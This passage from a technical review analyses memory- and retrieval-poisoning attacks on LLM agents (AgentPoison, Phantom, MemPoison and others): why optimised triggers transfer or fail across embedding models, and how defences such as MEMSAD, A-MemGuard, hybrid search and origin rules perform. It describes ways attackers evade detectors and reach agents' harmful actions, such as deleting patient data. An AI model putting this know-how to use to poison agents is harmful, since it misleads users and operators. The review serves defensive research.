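This comparison used one embedding model and varied the questions and collections. Changing the model should have a similar effect, since each model scores the legitimate records differently, but Chang and colleagues did not measure the competition across models.

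A trigger that still has an effect can fail because of competition. Suppose an attacker builds a trigger on model A, but the victim's agent uses model B and fetches one record.

| Invented similarities | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted key and the request without the trigger | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Planted key and the request with the trigger | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Best legitimate key and the request with the trigger | 0.80 | 0.88 |
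| Planted key's lead | +0.12 | −0.04 |

On model B, the trigger raises the planted key's similarity by 0.14, to 0.84, but the attack fails because the best legitimate key scores 0.88. On model A, the planted key scores 0.92 and the best legitimate key scores 0.80. If only one of these scores had changed on model B, the attack would still have succeeded, because the planted key would have led by 0.84 to 0.80 or by 0.92 to 0.88.

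With AgentPoison, the two changes are likely to occur together because the trigger moves the embedding of the request itself. If the trigger has a weaker effect in model B, the planted keys score lower and the legitimate keys score higher. In the attack by Chang and colleagues, the question doesn't change, so the attacker can't influence the legitimate documents' scores.

The result also depends on how many records the agent fetches. If the second-best legitimate key scores 0.83 on model B, an agent that fetches two records would get one legitimate and one planted record, which would not meet AgentPoison's strict measure of success.

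In a success rate, the result on model B also counts the same as a complete failure, in which the trigger has no effect. But if the planted key is only 0.04 behind, the attack may work on a slightly different request or in a memory with fewer relevant records. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by reporting the planted key's lead or deficit along with the success rate.

### Do embedding models share a geometry?

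If different embedding models arranged texts similarly, a trigger built on one would have a good chance of working on the others. The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts something like this similarity, since it holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable.

In the extreme case, model B's vectors are simply model A's vectors rotated, so that $E_B(x)=Q\,E_A(x)$ for every text $x$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The individual vectors would be in different places, but rotation changes neither lengths nor angles, so

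$$E_B(x)\cdot E_B(y)=E_A(x)\cdot E_A(y).$$

If two embedding models ranked all records identically for every query, every trigger would transfer perfectly between them. Li and colleagues found near-total transfer failures among their eight models, which shows that these models do not rank records identically when optimised strings are involved. The models could still agree closely on ordinary text.

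*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence of such agreement. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's vectors into another's through a common space, without examples of the same text embedded by both models. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors that the second network misclassifies as real. The training also requires that a vector return to its starting point when translated there and back, and that translation preserve the similarities between pairs of texts.

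The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.96 to the correct ones. GTR and GTE are built on different language models, and their vectors for the same text had an average similarity of 0.04 before translation and 0.87 after it. The correct text was the nearest of 8,192 candidates for 93% of the translated vectors.

GTE, E5 and Stella all build on BERT, and their raw vectors gave the correct match 99% to 100% of the time without translation. A shared starting model can therefore leave clear similarities in the final vectors, but Phantom's failure on DPR shows that it doesn't guarantee that a trigger will transfer.

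The result most relevant to triggers comes from a test in which Jha and colleagues trained the translator on Wikipedia-based text and then applied it to medical records. For translation between GTR and E5, the share of correct matches fell from 84% to 1%, although the average cosine similarity only fell from 0.83 to 0.82. A translation can therefore be close on average and still get the ranking almost entirely wrong, and an agent fetches records according to that ranking.

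GTE and Stella still matched perfectly on medical records, even though other pairs did not. But a string of unrelated word fragments is probably much further from the training text than a medical record is. Jha and colleagues found that models share a geometry for ordinary language, but they did not test optimised strings, so their results don't establish whether it extends to triggers.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) later narrowed the claim. It argues that the usual measures overstate how similar models are, partly because networks with wide layers score as similar by chance and partly because researchers compare many layers and pick the best match. After correcting for both effects, the paper still found that different models place the same items close together, but it found little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

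*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this. It reports that models agree about which items are related, not only among close neighbours but also in the large-scale structure, and that they agree much less on exact distances and similarities.

On either account, embedding models are more alike in how they relate texts to each other than in the numbers in their embeddings. This favours attacks that rely on plain meaning, such as PipePoison. An optimised trigger depends instead on how strongly a model responds to a strange phrase, and these findings do not imply that different models respond similarly.

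### Narrow cones and empty regions

The other argument for transfer is based on anisotropy. In many embedding models, the vectors of ordinary texts crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have fairly high similarity. All 40 models in *Sticking to the Mean* showed this to some extent. If most directions are empty on every model, an attacker might expect a trigger that reaches an empty region on one model to reach one on another.

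Wang and colleagues built MemPoison triggers on each of eight embedding models and tested them on the others. The triggers worked well for many pairs of models but were weaker when the victim used aMPNet. They also measured the similarity of 5,000 random pairs of texts on each model, which was high on ANCE, E5 and Arctic and lower on MiniLM and aMPNet. Triggers generally transferred better to models with higher similarity, that is, with narrower cones.

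With only eight models, this correlation could have other causes. Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation in hubness, the tendency of a few vectors in a crowded space to be close to many others and so appear in many search results. But a planted record close to everything would also appear for ordinary requests, which the attacker wants to avoid.

A simple model shows what a cone can and can't do for the attacker. Suppose that every ordinary text has the vector

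$$E(x)=\sqrt{\rho}\,m+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,u(x).$$

Here $m$ is a direction common to all texts, and $u(x)$ is a vector at right angles to it that carries the text's own meaning. Both have length 1. The similarity of two texts is then

$$\cos(x,y)=\rho+(1-\rho)\,u(x)\cdot u(y).$$

With $\rho=0.8$, unrelated texts have a similarity of 0.8. Two keys that would score 0.5 and 0.6 against a request without the common direction score 0.90 and 0.92 with it. The gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.02 but the order stays the same, so a narrow cone alone doesn't change which records an agent fetches.

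An experiment by Li and colleagues fits this conclusion. They trained a small Qwen model with a penalty for crowding, which reduced the average similarity between finance texts from 0.80 to 0.14. The model's search score on those texts stayed at 35.5.

The cone matters if the trigger moves texts out of it. Suppose a triggered request's vector is at right angles to $m$. Its similarity to any legitimate key can then be at most $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is 0.45 for $\rho=0.8$. A planted key that has also left the cone can score up to 1, so it easily outranks the legitimate keys if it and the request have moved in similar directions. On a model with $\rho=0.1$, the limit for legitimate keys is 0.95, so leaving the cone hardly guarantees the planted key a higher score. This could be why models with narrower cones were easier targets for MemPoison.

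This argument holds only if the trigger also moves texts out of the cone on the victim's model. Even if both models have empty space, a phrase that moves a text far on one may barely move it on the other. The argument also applies only to attacks such as AgentPoison and MemPoison, in which the request contains the trigger. In the attack by Chang and colleagues, the question is ordinary text and stays inside the cone, so a text planted in an empty region would be far from the question.

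Li and colleagues also found that crowding correlated strongly with vulnerability to corpus poisoning on MS MARCO (0.91 across seven models). But these were direct attacks, so the result concerns how easy a model is to attack when the attacker has its weights. The model trained with the crowding penalty was no more stable when the researchers misspelled or reworded queries. They did not report whether it resisted poisoning better, so it is unclear whether crowding itself makes an attack easier.

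### Exclusivity and transfer

The shared-geometry findings suggest that ordinary wording transfers better between embedding models. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes poisoned texts that keep a natural meaning. The texts were optimised on Contriever and tested on five other retrieval systems, where they ranked in the top ten for 64.7% of queries on average. Success was highest on DPR, at 72.8%, which the paper attributes to DPR's architectural similarity to Contriever. But Phantom's passage failed to transfer between the same two models, so architecture can't be the main reason. The wording of the texts is a more likely reason, though the two attacks also target different questions.

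Using ordinary wording instead of a secret phrase limits the attack and makes it easier to discover. Like PipePoison's texts, a poisoned record about refunds works only on its own subject, where it has to compete with genuine records. Innocent users will also set off the attack, and an operator may test the agent on refund questions. A secret phrase avoids these drawbacks on the embedding model it was built for.

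Keeping the attack exclusive conflicts with making it transfer reliably to other embedding models. For the attack to stay exclusive, the trigger has to override the meaning of the rest of the request, so that a question about refunds and a question about shipping both retrieve the same planted record. For reliable transfer, the attacker wants the planted record's position in the embedding space to follow from its meaning, because different models represent meaning similarly. AgentPoison's coherence loss doesn't resolve this conflict, because it makes the triggered request read more smoothly without giving the trigger a distinct meaning that other models would capture.

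A rare but meaningful phrase might be a compromise. Unusual names seldom occur in ordinary requests, and many models probably rely heavily on names to represent what a text is about. MemPoison's triggers resemble names, and they transferred well between many of the models. However, optimised triggers did better than random name-like ones when the memory was large, so resembling a name was not enough on its own. That comparison did not test transfer to another embedding model, so it is unclear how much the optimisation contributed to transfer, as it is for AgentPoison.

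### The parallel with jailbreak strings

Researchers had a similar debate earlier about jailbreak strings. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that a string optimised on open language models could also jailbreak other models, including commercial ones. Many people concluded that such strings work universally.

Meade and colleagues tested the claim on 13 open models with the same search method, GCG. They optimised each 20-token string on 25 harmful instructions and measured how much it raised the share of harmful replies compared with the instructions alone. This removes the base rate, which the published AgentPoison results include.

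The strings transferred inconsistently. They worked on some models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers, but mostly failed on models trained with preference methods, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Strings built on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model didn't work on the other. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little to GPT-4.

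Strings optimised on the larger Llama 2 model raised its share of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points, so transfer does not explain every failure. A string can fail because the target is hard to attack with any string, or because the string was built for a different model. The same distinction applies to embedding models. Contriever was easy to attack with documents built for it but resisted those built for other models. The version of GTE that Li and colleagues tested resisted even documents built for it.

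*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a more general account. It distinguishes attacks on the input, such as edits to a text or image, from attacks that directly alter a model's internal representations. The paper analyzes a simple case in which two networks always give the same output for the same input but use different internal representations. It proves that a change to the input affects both networks in the same way, but a change to one network's representation need not work on the other. In experiments with image classifiers and language models, attacks on internal representations worked on the model they were built for but did not transfer to others. Among models that process both images and text, these attacks did transfer when the models' internal geometries were similar enough.

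An AgentPoison trigger is text, so it counts as an attack on the input and, by this account, can transfer. But the proof assumes that the two networks agree on every input. Two embedding models would therefore have to rank records identically for every request, including requests that contain a string of odd tokens. Real embedding models agree fairly well on ordinary language, but the attacker chooses the trigger because it makes one of them behave unusually.

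## Defences, and whether changing the embedding model is one

Triggers often fail on embedding models they weren't built for, so developers might protect an agent by using an embedding model that attackers don't have. They can also alter the request, check records before storing them, change how the agent searches its memory, compare the records it retrieves, or restrict its actions.

### Filtering and rephrasing the request

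Chen and colleagues tested AgentPoison against two defences that act on the request. A perplexity filter rejects requests whose perplexity is above a set limit. The rephrasing defence uses a language model to rewrite the whole request, which may remove the trigger, before the agent searches its memory.

Neither defence reduced the attack's success much on two of the three agents. On the driving agent, end-to-end attack success was 47.2% with the filter and 50.0% with rephrasing, compared with 56.8% in the undefended main experiment. On the question-answering agent, it was 61.2% and 62.0%, slightly above the undefended 58.6%. The filter worked much better against GCG, whose triggers look garbled, and cut its success on the driving agent from 37.8% to 4.6%. AgentPoison's triggered requests have almost the same range of perplexities as ordinary ones, so a filter can't reject them without also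 rejecting many legitimate requests.

Rephrasing did protect the health-records agent. The attack's retrieval success fell from 98.9% to 34.0% and its end-to-end success from 58.3% to 17.0%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues report this result only in an appendix, and in the main text they call the trigger resilient to both defences. The records agent's trigger has only two tokens, and a model rephrasing a question about patients may leave them out because they are irrelevant to the question. Retrieval success stayed high when the researchers rephrased only the trigger, so the defence probably works mainly by dropping the trigger rather than rewording it.

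In question answering, retrieval success was 94.4% with rephrasing, compared with 65.5% in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the settings probably differed too, as in the tests with altered triggers. Without an undefended result under the same settings, the question-answering figures don't show whether rephrasing helped. The 62.0% end-to-end figure also includes ordinary mistakes, since the agent with rephrasing answered 39.9% of trigger-free questions incorrectly.

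Paraphrasing the question had a clearer benefit in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, where AgentPoison's planted texts contain instructions to refuse to answer. It reduced the attack's success from 99% to 48% on Natural Questions. Paraphrasing requires an extra model call per request and could lose a detail such as a patient's number. It should help less against Phantom, whose trigger is an ordinary name that the user wants to ask about.

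### Checking records before storage

A poisoned record can look harmless on its own, especially if it is a genuine case with an odd phrase added. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memory entries.

MEMSAD, the defence developed by Gowda, instead compares each new entry with recent requests. For an entry $c$ and a list of recent requests $\mathcal{H}$, its basic score is

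$$s(c)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{H}}\cos\big(E(c),E(q)\big).$$

MEMSAD rejects the entry if $s(c)>\mu+\kappa\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of known legitimate entries, and $\kappa$ is set to 2. The version Gowda tested averages $s(c)$ with the entry's mean similarity to all recent requests. The idea is that an entry is retrieved only if it is close to the request, so an attacker who lowers the entry's score also makes it less likely to be retrieved.

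AgentPoison largely avoids this check because its entries don't need to be close to ordinary requests. In Gowda's tests, the planted entries had a similarity of about 0.78 to requests with the trigger but only 0.45 to the same kind of request without it. MEMSAD caught none of them with its normal calibration and all of them when Gowda calibrated it on triggered requests. A defender would have triggered requests to calibrate on only if the attacker had already started using the trigger or the defender already knew what it was.

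MEMSAD takes about two milliseconds per entry and raised no false alarms in these tests, but it caught only 40% of MINJA's entries and 20% of InjecMEM's. Gowda proves that small continuous changes to an entry's vector can't reduce the basic score without also reducing its similarity to the request. But attackers change an entry's wording, which can lower the score enough to pass while leaving the entry in the top results. An attacker who knew the detector's settings could reword 80% to 100% of entries to evade it without reducing their retrieval.

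Gowda also tested a watermark, a statistical pattern that the system adds to legitimate entries when it writes them, so that it can reject any entry without the pattern. This caught every planted entry in simulation and would suit AgentPoison's original setting, in which an outsider writes directly to the store. It fails if the agent can automatically save text without going through the controlled writing step. A combination of defences also caught every planted entry, but the watermark made up half of the combination's weight.

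Other systems use a language model to screen memories. *HEAMS* (2026) tested this on 360 attacks of six types. Without screening, poisoned memories influenced 60% of the agent's answers. Screening both new and retrieved memories reduced this to 11.4%. *When Agents Remember Too Much* also found that checking memories both when they are saved and when they are retrieved worked better than checking only when they are saved. Under one policy for deciding what to save, attacks still succeeded 84% of the time on average. Combining saving policies with screening at retrieval reduced the average to below 12% for most language models and 20% for Llama.

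Gowda found that screening with GPT-4o-mini was about a thousand times slower than MEMSAD, which implies that GPT-4o-mini took roughly two seconds per entry. A strict screen also blocks some legitimate memories. *MemSentry* (2026) reduces that problem by sending doubtful changes to review or quarantine before they can affect the memory, but somebody then has to review them.

Thornton (2026) notes in *Semantic Chameleon* that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists weaknesses in vectors and embeddings among its ten main risks for language-model applications. OWASP also has a reference tool called Agent Memory Guard. According to Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense*, the tool screens memory reads and writes, can redact, quarantine or block an entry, and keeps cryptographic fingerprints and snapshots of the memory.

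A fingerprint shows whether someone has altered a record, but not whether a new record is trustworthy. Snapshots may be more useful against poisoning. Restoring one from before the attack removes the planted records and any later ones derived from them, but also everything legitimate the agent has learned since. The comparison gives no attack success rates for the tool.

### Changing how the agent searches

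Hybrid search combines vector similarity with a keyword score, usually from a formula called BM25. BM25 rewards words that a record shares with the request, and gives more credit for words that are rare in the collection. Thornton rescaled both scores to lie between 0 and 1 for each request and combined them as

$$\mathrm{score}=\alpha\,\hat v+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b,$$

where $\hat v$ is the vector score, $\hat b$ the keyword score and $\alpha$ the weight on vectors.

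The attack in these tests uses two planted documents and succeeds in retrieval only if both reach the top five results. The user's request contains no special phrase. On 67,941 posts from a security question-and-answer site, gradient-based optimisation succeeded in 19 of 50 attempts (38%) with vector search alone. With hybrid search, it failed in all 50, whether the weighting $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Hybrid search also scores shared words, and the optimisation had brought the documents close to the request in the embedding space without giving them many of its words.

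An attacker who optimised for both scores did much better. Thornton reports success rates of 20% to 44% for this joint attack, counting only attacks whose documents also stayed out of the results for most ordinary requests. By that measure, the original attack had succeeded 6% of the time with vector search alone. The original 38% came from a looser measure, by which the joint attack succeeded in all 25 attempts at every weight.

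| Search method | Attack | Both documents retrieved (%) | Both retrieved, and rarely for ordinary requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors only | Optimised for vectors | 38 | 6 |
| Hybrid, all three weights | Optimised for vectors | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid, $\alpha=0.7$ | Optimised for both | 100 | 20 |
| Hybrid, $\alpha=0.5$ | Optimised for both | 100 | 36 |
| Hybrid, $\alpha=0.3$ | Optimised for both | 100 | 44 |

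The joint attack did better against hybrid search than the simpler attack did against vector search. This may be partly because Thornton ran the joint attack on a sample of only 2,000 documents, where the planted ones had less competition. Still, the results show that hybrid search stops attackers who ignore keywords, and they give little reason to expect it to stop attackers who take keywords into account. The joint attack also became more successful as keywords gained weight, which fits poorly with Thornton's advice to set $\alpha$ at 0.5 or lower. Thornton didn't measure how hybrid search affected the quality of ordinary results.

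Keyword matching might even help AgentPoison, whose trigger appears in both the request and the planted keys. A common version of BM25 gives a word that occurs in $n$ of $N$ records the weight

$$\ln\Big(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\Big).$$

Suppose a memory has 702 records and a trigger word occurs only in the two planted ones. The trigger word's weight is about 5.6, compared with 0.7 for a word that occurs in half the records, so matching it counts about as much as matching eight such common words.

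Hybrid search, which combines vector and keyword scores, could retrieve the planted record even when the trigger fails on the agent's embedding model. Suppose the best legitimate record has a rescaled vector score of 1.0 and the planted record 0.9, so vector search alone ranks the legitimate one higher. If their keyword scores are 0.5 and 1.0, hybrid search with $\alpha=0.5$ gives the legitimate record 0.75 and the planted one 0.95. The attacker can raise the keyword score without knowing the embedding model.

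There appears to be no published test of AgentPoison against hybrid search. The closest evidence is Thornton's finding that giving keywords more weight helped an attacker who supplied the right words. MemoryGraft's high retrieval rate on an agent that used both keyword and embedding search is consistent with this, although that attack used no trigger.

Document systems often divide long texts into chunks and embed each chunk separately. Chunking could separate an optimised passage from the instruction it is meant to deliver, or split the passage itself. Phantom's long passages are more likely to be split than AgentPoison's short keys.

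A reranker is a second model that reads the request alongside each search result and reorders the results, so the attacker has to influence two models. Reranking should help most when the first search returns many more records than the attacker planted. It can't help if all the results are poisoned. AgentPoison did well against the driving agent, which has a similar selection step, but Chen and colleagues didn't run the agent without that step, so we don't know whether it gave any protection. The effect of chunking on AgentPoison is also untested.

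Defenders can also watch for suspicious patterns in what the agent retrieves. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) checks the metadata of retrieved entries for signs of coordination, such as several entries that arrived in a burst or came from the same writer, and then uses a language model to judge borderline cases. This approach is suited to detecting attacks that plant many records, but a single planted record leaves no group pattern to detect.

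Thornton's monitor records how often the system retrieves each document for sensitive requests ($f_s$) and ordinary requests ($f_o$), and computes a suspicion score of $f_s/(f_s+f_o)$. A backdoor record should score near 1 if defenders can identify the requests that trigger it. In tests with few false alarms, the monitor caught 66.7% of attacks on a Wikipedia collection but only 16.7% on the security site, where many legitimate documents are also about sensitive subjects.

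### Comparing the fetched records

An agent that retrieves several records can process each one separately before combining the results, so that one poisoned record can't affect how it interprets the others. Chen and colleagues argue that this defence, known as isolate-then-aggregate, can hardly stop AgentPoison because the attack can cause every retrieved record to be a poisoned one, but they didn't test this.

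Zhang and colleagues tested a defence of this kind, RobustRAG, along with several others. The table shows results for their refusal version of AgentPoison on Natural Questions. All five texts that the undefended system retrieved were poisoned.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Correct answers to triggered questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 |
| Perplexity filter on stored texts | 100 | 0 |
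| RobustRAG | 49 | 40 |
| AstuteRAG | 8 | 67 |
| InstructRAG | 4 | 71 |
| TrustRAG | 2 | 67 |

AstuteRAG and InstructRAG change how the system uses retrieved texts, while TrustRAG combines such changes with filtering. Their good results may depend on the attack's goal. A model can often answer a general-knowledge question without the retrieved texts, so it can still answer if it ignores an instruction to refuse. Attacks that planted a false answer still succeeded 36% to 62% of the time against InstructRAG and 33% to 69% against AstuteRAG, but only 3% to 6% against TrustRAG. AgentPoison's original records show an agent taking the wrong action, which is closer to a false answer than to a refusal. The table has no results for that case.

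A-MemGuard, the defence by Wei and colleagues, compares the reasoning that each retrieved record leads to. For each record, a language model writes out how the record bears on the request, then extracts a short chain of entities and relations. A scoring function measures how much each chain differs from the rest, and the agent discards records whose chains differ too much. The agent also saves the discarded reasoning as a "lesson", which prompts it to reconsider if it later forms a similar plan.

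Suppose an agent fetches five solved cases. If one leads to deleting patient data and four lead to looking it up, the deletion stands out and the agent discards it. If four lead to deletion, the look-up stands out instead. Wei and colleagues assume that most of the memory is legitimate, as it is in the AgentPoison experiments. But the check compares only the fetched records, and the trigger is designed to make the agent fetch records that are mostly or all poisoned.

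Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard reduced attack success by more than 95% overall and more than 97% in tests on EHRAgent. Such a large reduction is plausible if the agent fetches more records than the attacker planted. For example, two poisoned records can't form a majority of five. But fetching more records makes the prompt longer, and an attacker with continuing access can plant more poisoned records.

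*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* later reported that A-MemGuard worked against attacks with few planted entries but failed when an attack filled the memory with consistent false ones. *MemForm* points out that a consensus check is undefined for a single record, so its adapted version of A-MemGuard skips the check in that case. A-MemGuard also adds computation to each request because the language model must reason about every fetched record separately. Wei and colleagues say that it reduces ordinary performance only slightly.

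*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* tested eight defences against PipePoison, whose false claims need no trigger. Without a defence, the attack succeeded end to end in 67% to 73% of cases.

| Defence | Where it acts | End-to-end success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Before storage | Little changed |
| Llama Guard, a general safety filter | Before storage | 59–63 |
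| GPT-5.4 as a detector of memory attacks | Before storage | 51–57 |
| Merging of conflicting memories | Memory management | 41–48 |
| Lower ranking for older memories, after 100 sessions on related subjects | Retrieval | 49–59 |
| Warning in the system prompt | Use | 53–61 |
| A-MemGuard | Use | 51–57 |
| Labels marking memories from tools as untrusted | Use | 51–56 |

None of the defences brought the attack's success rate below 41%, even though the attacker had tuned the texts without knowing about the defences. Merging conflicting memories worked best, probably because the memory also contained the correct information, which the false claim contradicted. An AgentPoison record of a genuine emergency stop doesn't contradict other memories, so merging would probably be less effective against it.

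The language model also provides some protection because it can refuse to follow a retrieved record. In Gowda's tests of AgentPoison, GPT-4o-mini followed a retrieved record in 20% of cases when it only wrote text, but in 48% when it had tools. Text-only tests may therefore understate the danger for agents. Safety training is also less likely to help if the target action is ordinary, such as stopping a car.

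### Limiting what a record can authorise

Even if the agent follows a poisoned record, its software can still block the resulting action. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes basing this decision on where the record came from. Under such a rule, the agent might be allowed to use a record from an outside web page to answer a question but not to authorise a payment.

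An agent can lose track of where information came from. If it summarises a web page and saves the summary, the result may look like the agent's own knowledge. The paper calls this laundering and tests three forms of it, along with a direct attack, on eight language models. The paper's defence reduced the success rate of both direct and laundered attacks to zero. Laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time against a defence that scored records by how trustworthy their content seemed, and 47% of the time against one that tracked each record's lineage.

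The defence added no noticeable delay, and the agent still took every legitimate action in the tests. But the tests used only two kinds of legitimate action as controls, so the defence might restrict an agent with more varied work. A strict origin rule could also prevent an agent from using outside information it needs.

Origin rules have an advantage over the other defences against triggers because they don't depend on recognising the trigger or keeping the record out of the search results. It therefore makes no difference how well the attacker understands the embedding model. However, origin rules need trustworthy origin labels. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which checks memories when agents write, retrieve, promote and share them, acknowledges that forged metadata could defeat its checks. Accurate labels can also mislead. If developers download a poisoned set of driving experiences from a source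 they trust, every record in it will carry a trusted label.

Operators can also require human approval for risky actions or remove the agent's permission to take them. A hospital could require staff to confirm every deletion, or give a look-up agent a database account that can't delete anything. The restricted account would prevent the deletion in the AgentPoison experiment whatever the agent retrieved. Neither approach works for every agent, since a driving agent can't wait for approval before it brakes and must be able to stop. None of these studies measured how much approval reduces successful attacks, or how often tired staff would approve a harmful request.

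### A private or replaced embedding model

Changing the embedding model can deny the attacker the vectors and gradients needed to build a trigger for the agent's own search, but how much it denies depends on the replacement model.

| Change | What the attacker loses | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Another public model | Triggers that don't transfer to it | Download the new model and build a trigger on it |
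| A commercial model behind an API | Gradients | Buy vectors and search without gradients |
| A public model fine-tuned in private | The exact vectors and gradients | Use the public version as a surrogate |
| A model trained and kept in private | The exact model and its public base | Try triggers built on other models |

Switching from one public model to another provides little lasting protection. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks worked on all three embedding models they tested. They also found that search by cosine similarity was less vulnerable than search by dot product, so using it is an easy improvement that doesn't depend on secrecy.

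Some evidence supports keeping the embedding model private. Thornton tested three attacks against a collection of 156,777 documents from a network security company. Attack documents built for another collection and another embedding model never appeared in the results, while all three built with the company's own model ranked first or second. Thornton recommends using a non-standard embedding model, partly for this reason. But Thornton tried only three attacks of each kind, and the failed ones were built for the wrong collection as well as the wrong model, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

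In the closest test of fine-tuning, Phantom's passage for Contriever mostly failed after the model received further training. AgentPoison's shared trigger may be more robust, so a developer can't safely assume that one round of fine-tuning will affect every attack the same way.

Even a low transfer rate may not be enough. An attacker who can plant several records could try several triggers. If each of $m$ triggers has an independent chance $p$ of working on the private model, the chance that at least one works is

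$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

With $p=0.1$ and ten triggers, the chance that at least one works is about 65%. The figure is lower if the triggers are built in the same way, because they would tend to fail together. The attacker would still have to find out which one works, and each attempt adds suspicious records that the defender might notice.

Secrecy can also fail if an employee leaks the weights, or if the attacker has enough access to the agent to test triggers on it directly. A private embedding model does little against attacks that rely on meaning, such as PipePoison, which worked about equally well on every embedding model tried.

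To use a private embedding model, the developer needs suitable training data and has to check that search quality doesn't fall. They must also recalibrate any defence based on similarity scores, including MEMSAD, because a new model gives different scores. This work may be worthwhile if the agent needs a specialised model anyway. Otherwise, restricting who can write to the memory and what the agent can do protects against more kinds of attack.

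Before relying on a private embedding model, a developer can measure the protection it provides. The developer would build triggers on the public models an attacker is most likely to use, then try them on the private one, with random phrases of the same length as a control. Good results would apply only to the attacks tested, but they would be better evidence of protection than the model's secrecy alone.

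Replacing the embedding model after an attack can disable a trigger, but it leaves the poisoned records in memory. Those records are embedded again with everything else, and the old trigger may still retrieve them. An operator therefore needs to first find and delete the poisoned records, along with any that the agent created by following them, and stop the attacker from writing more.
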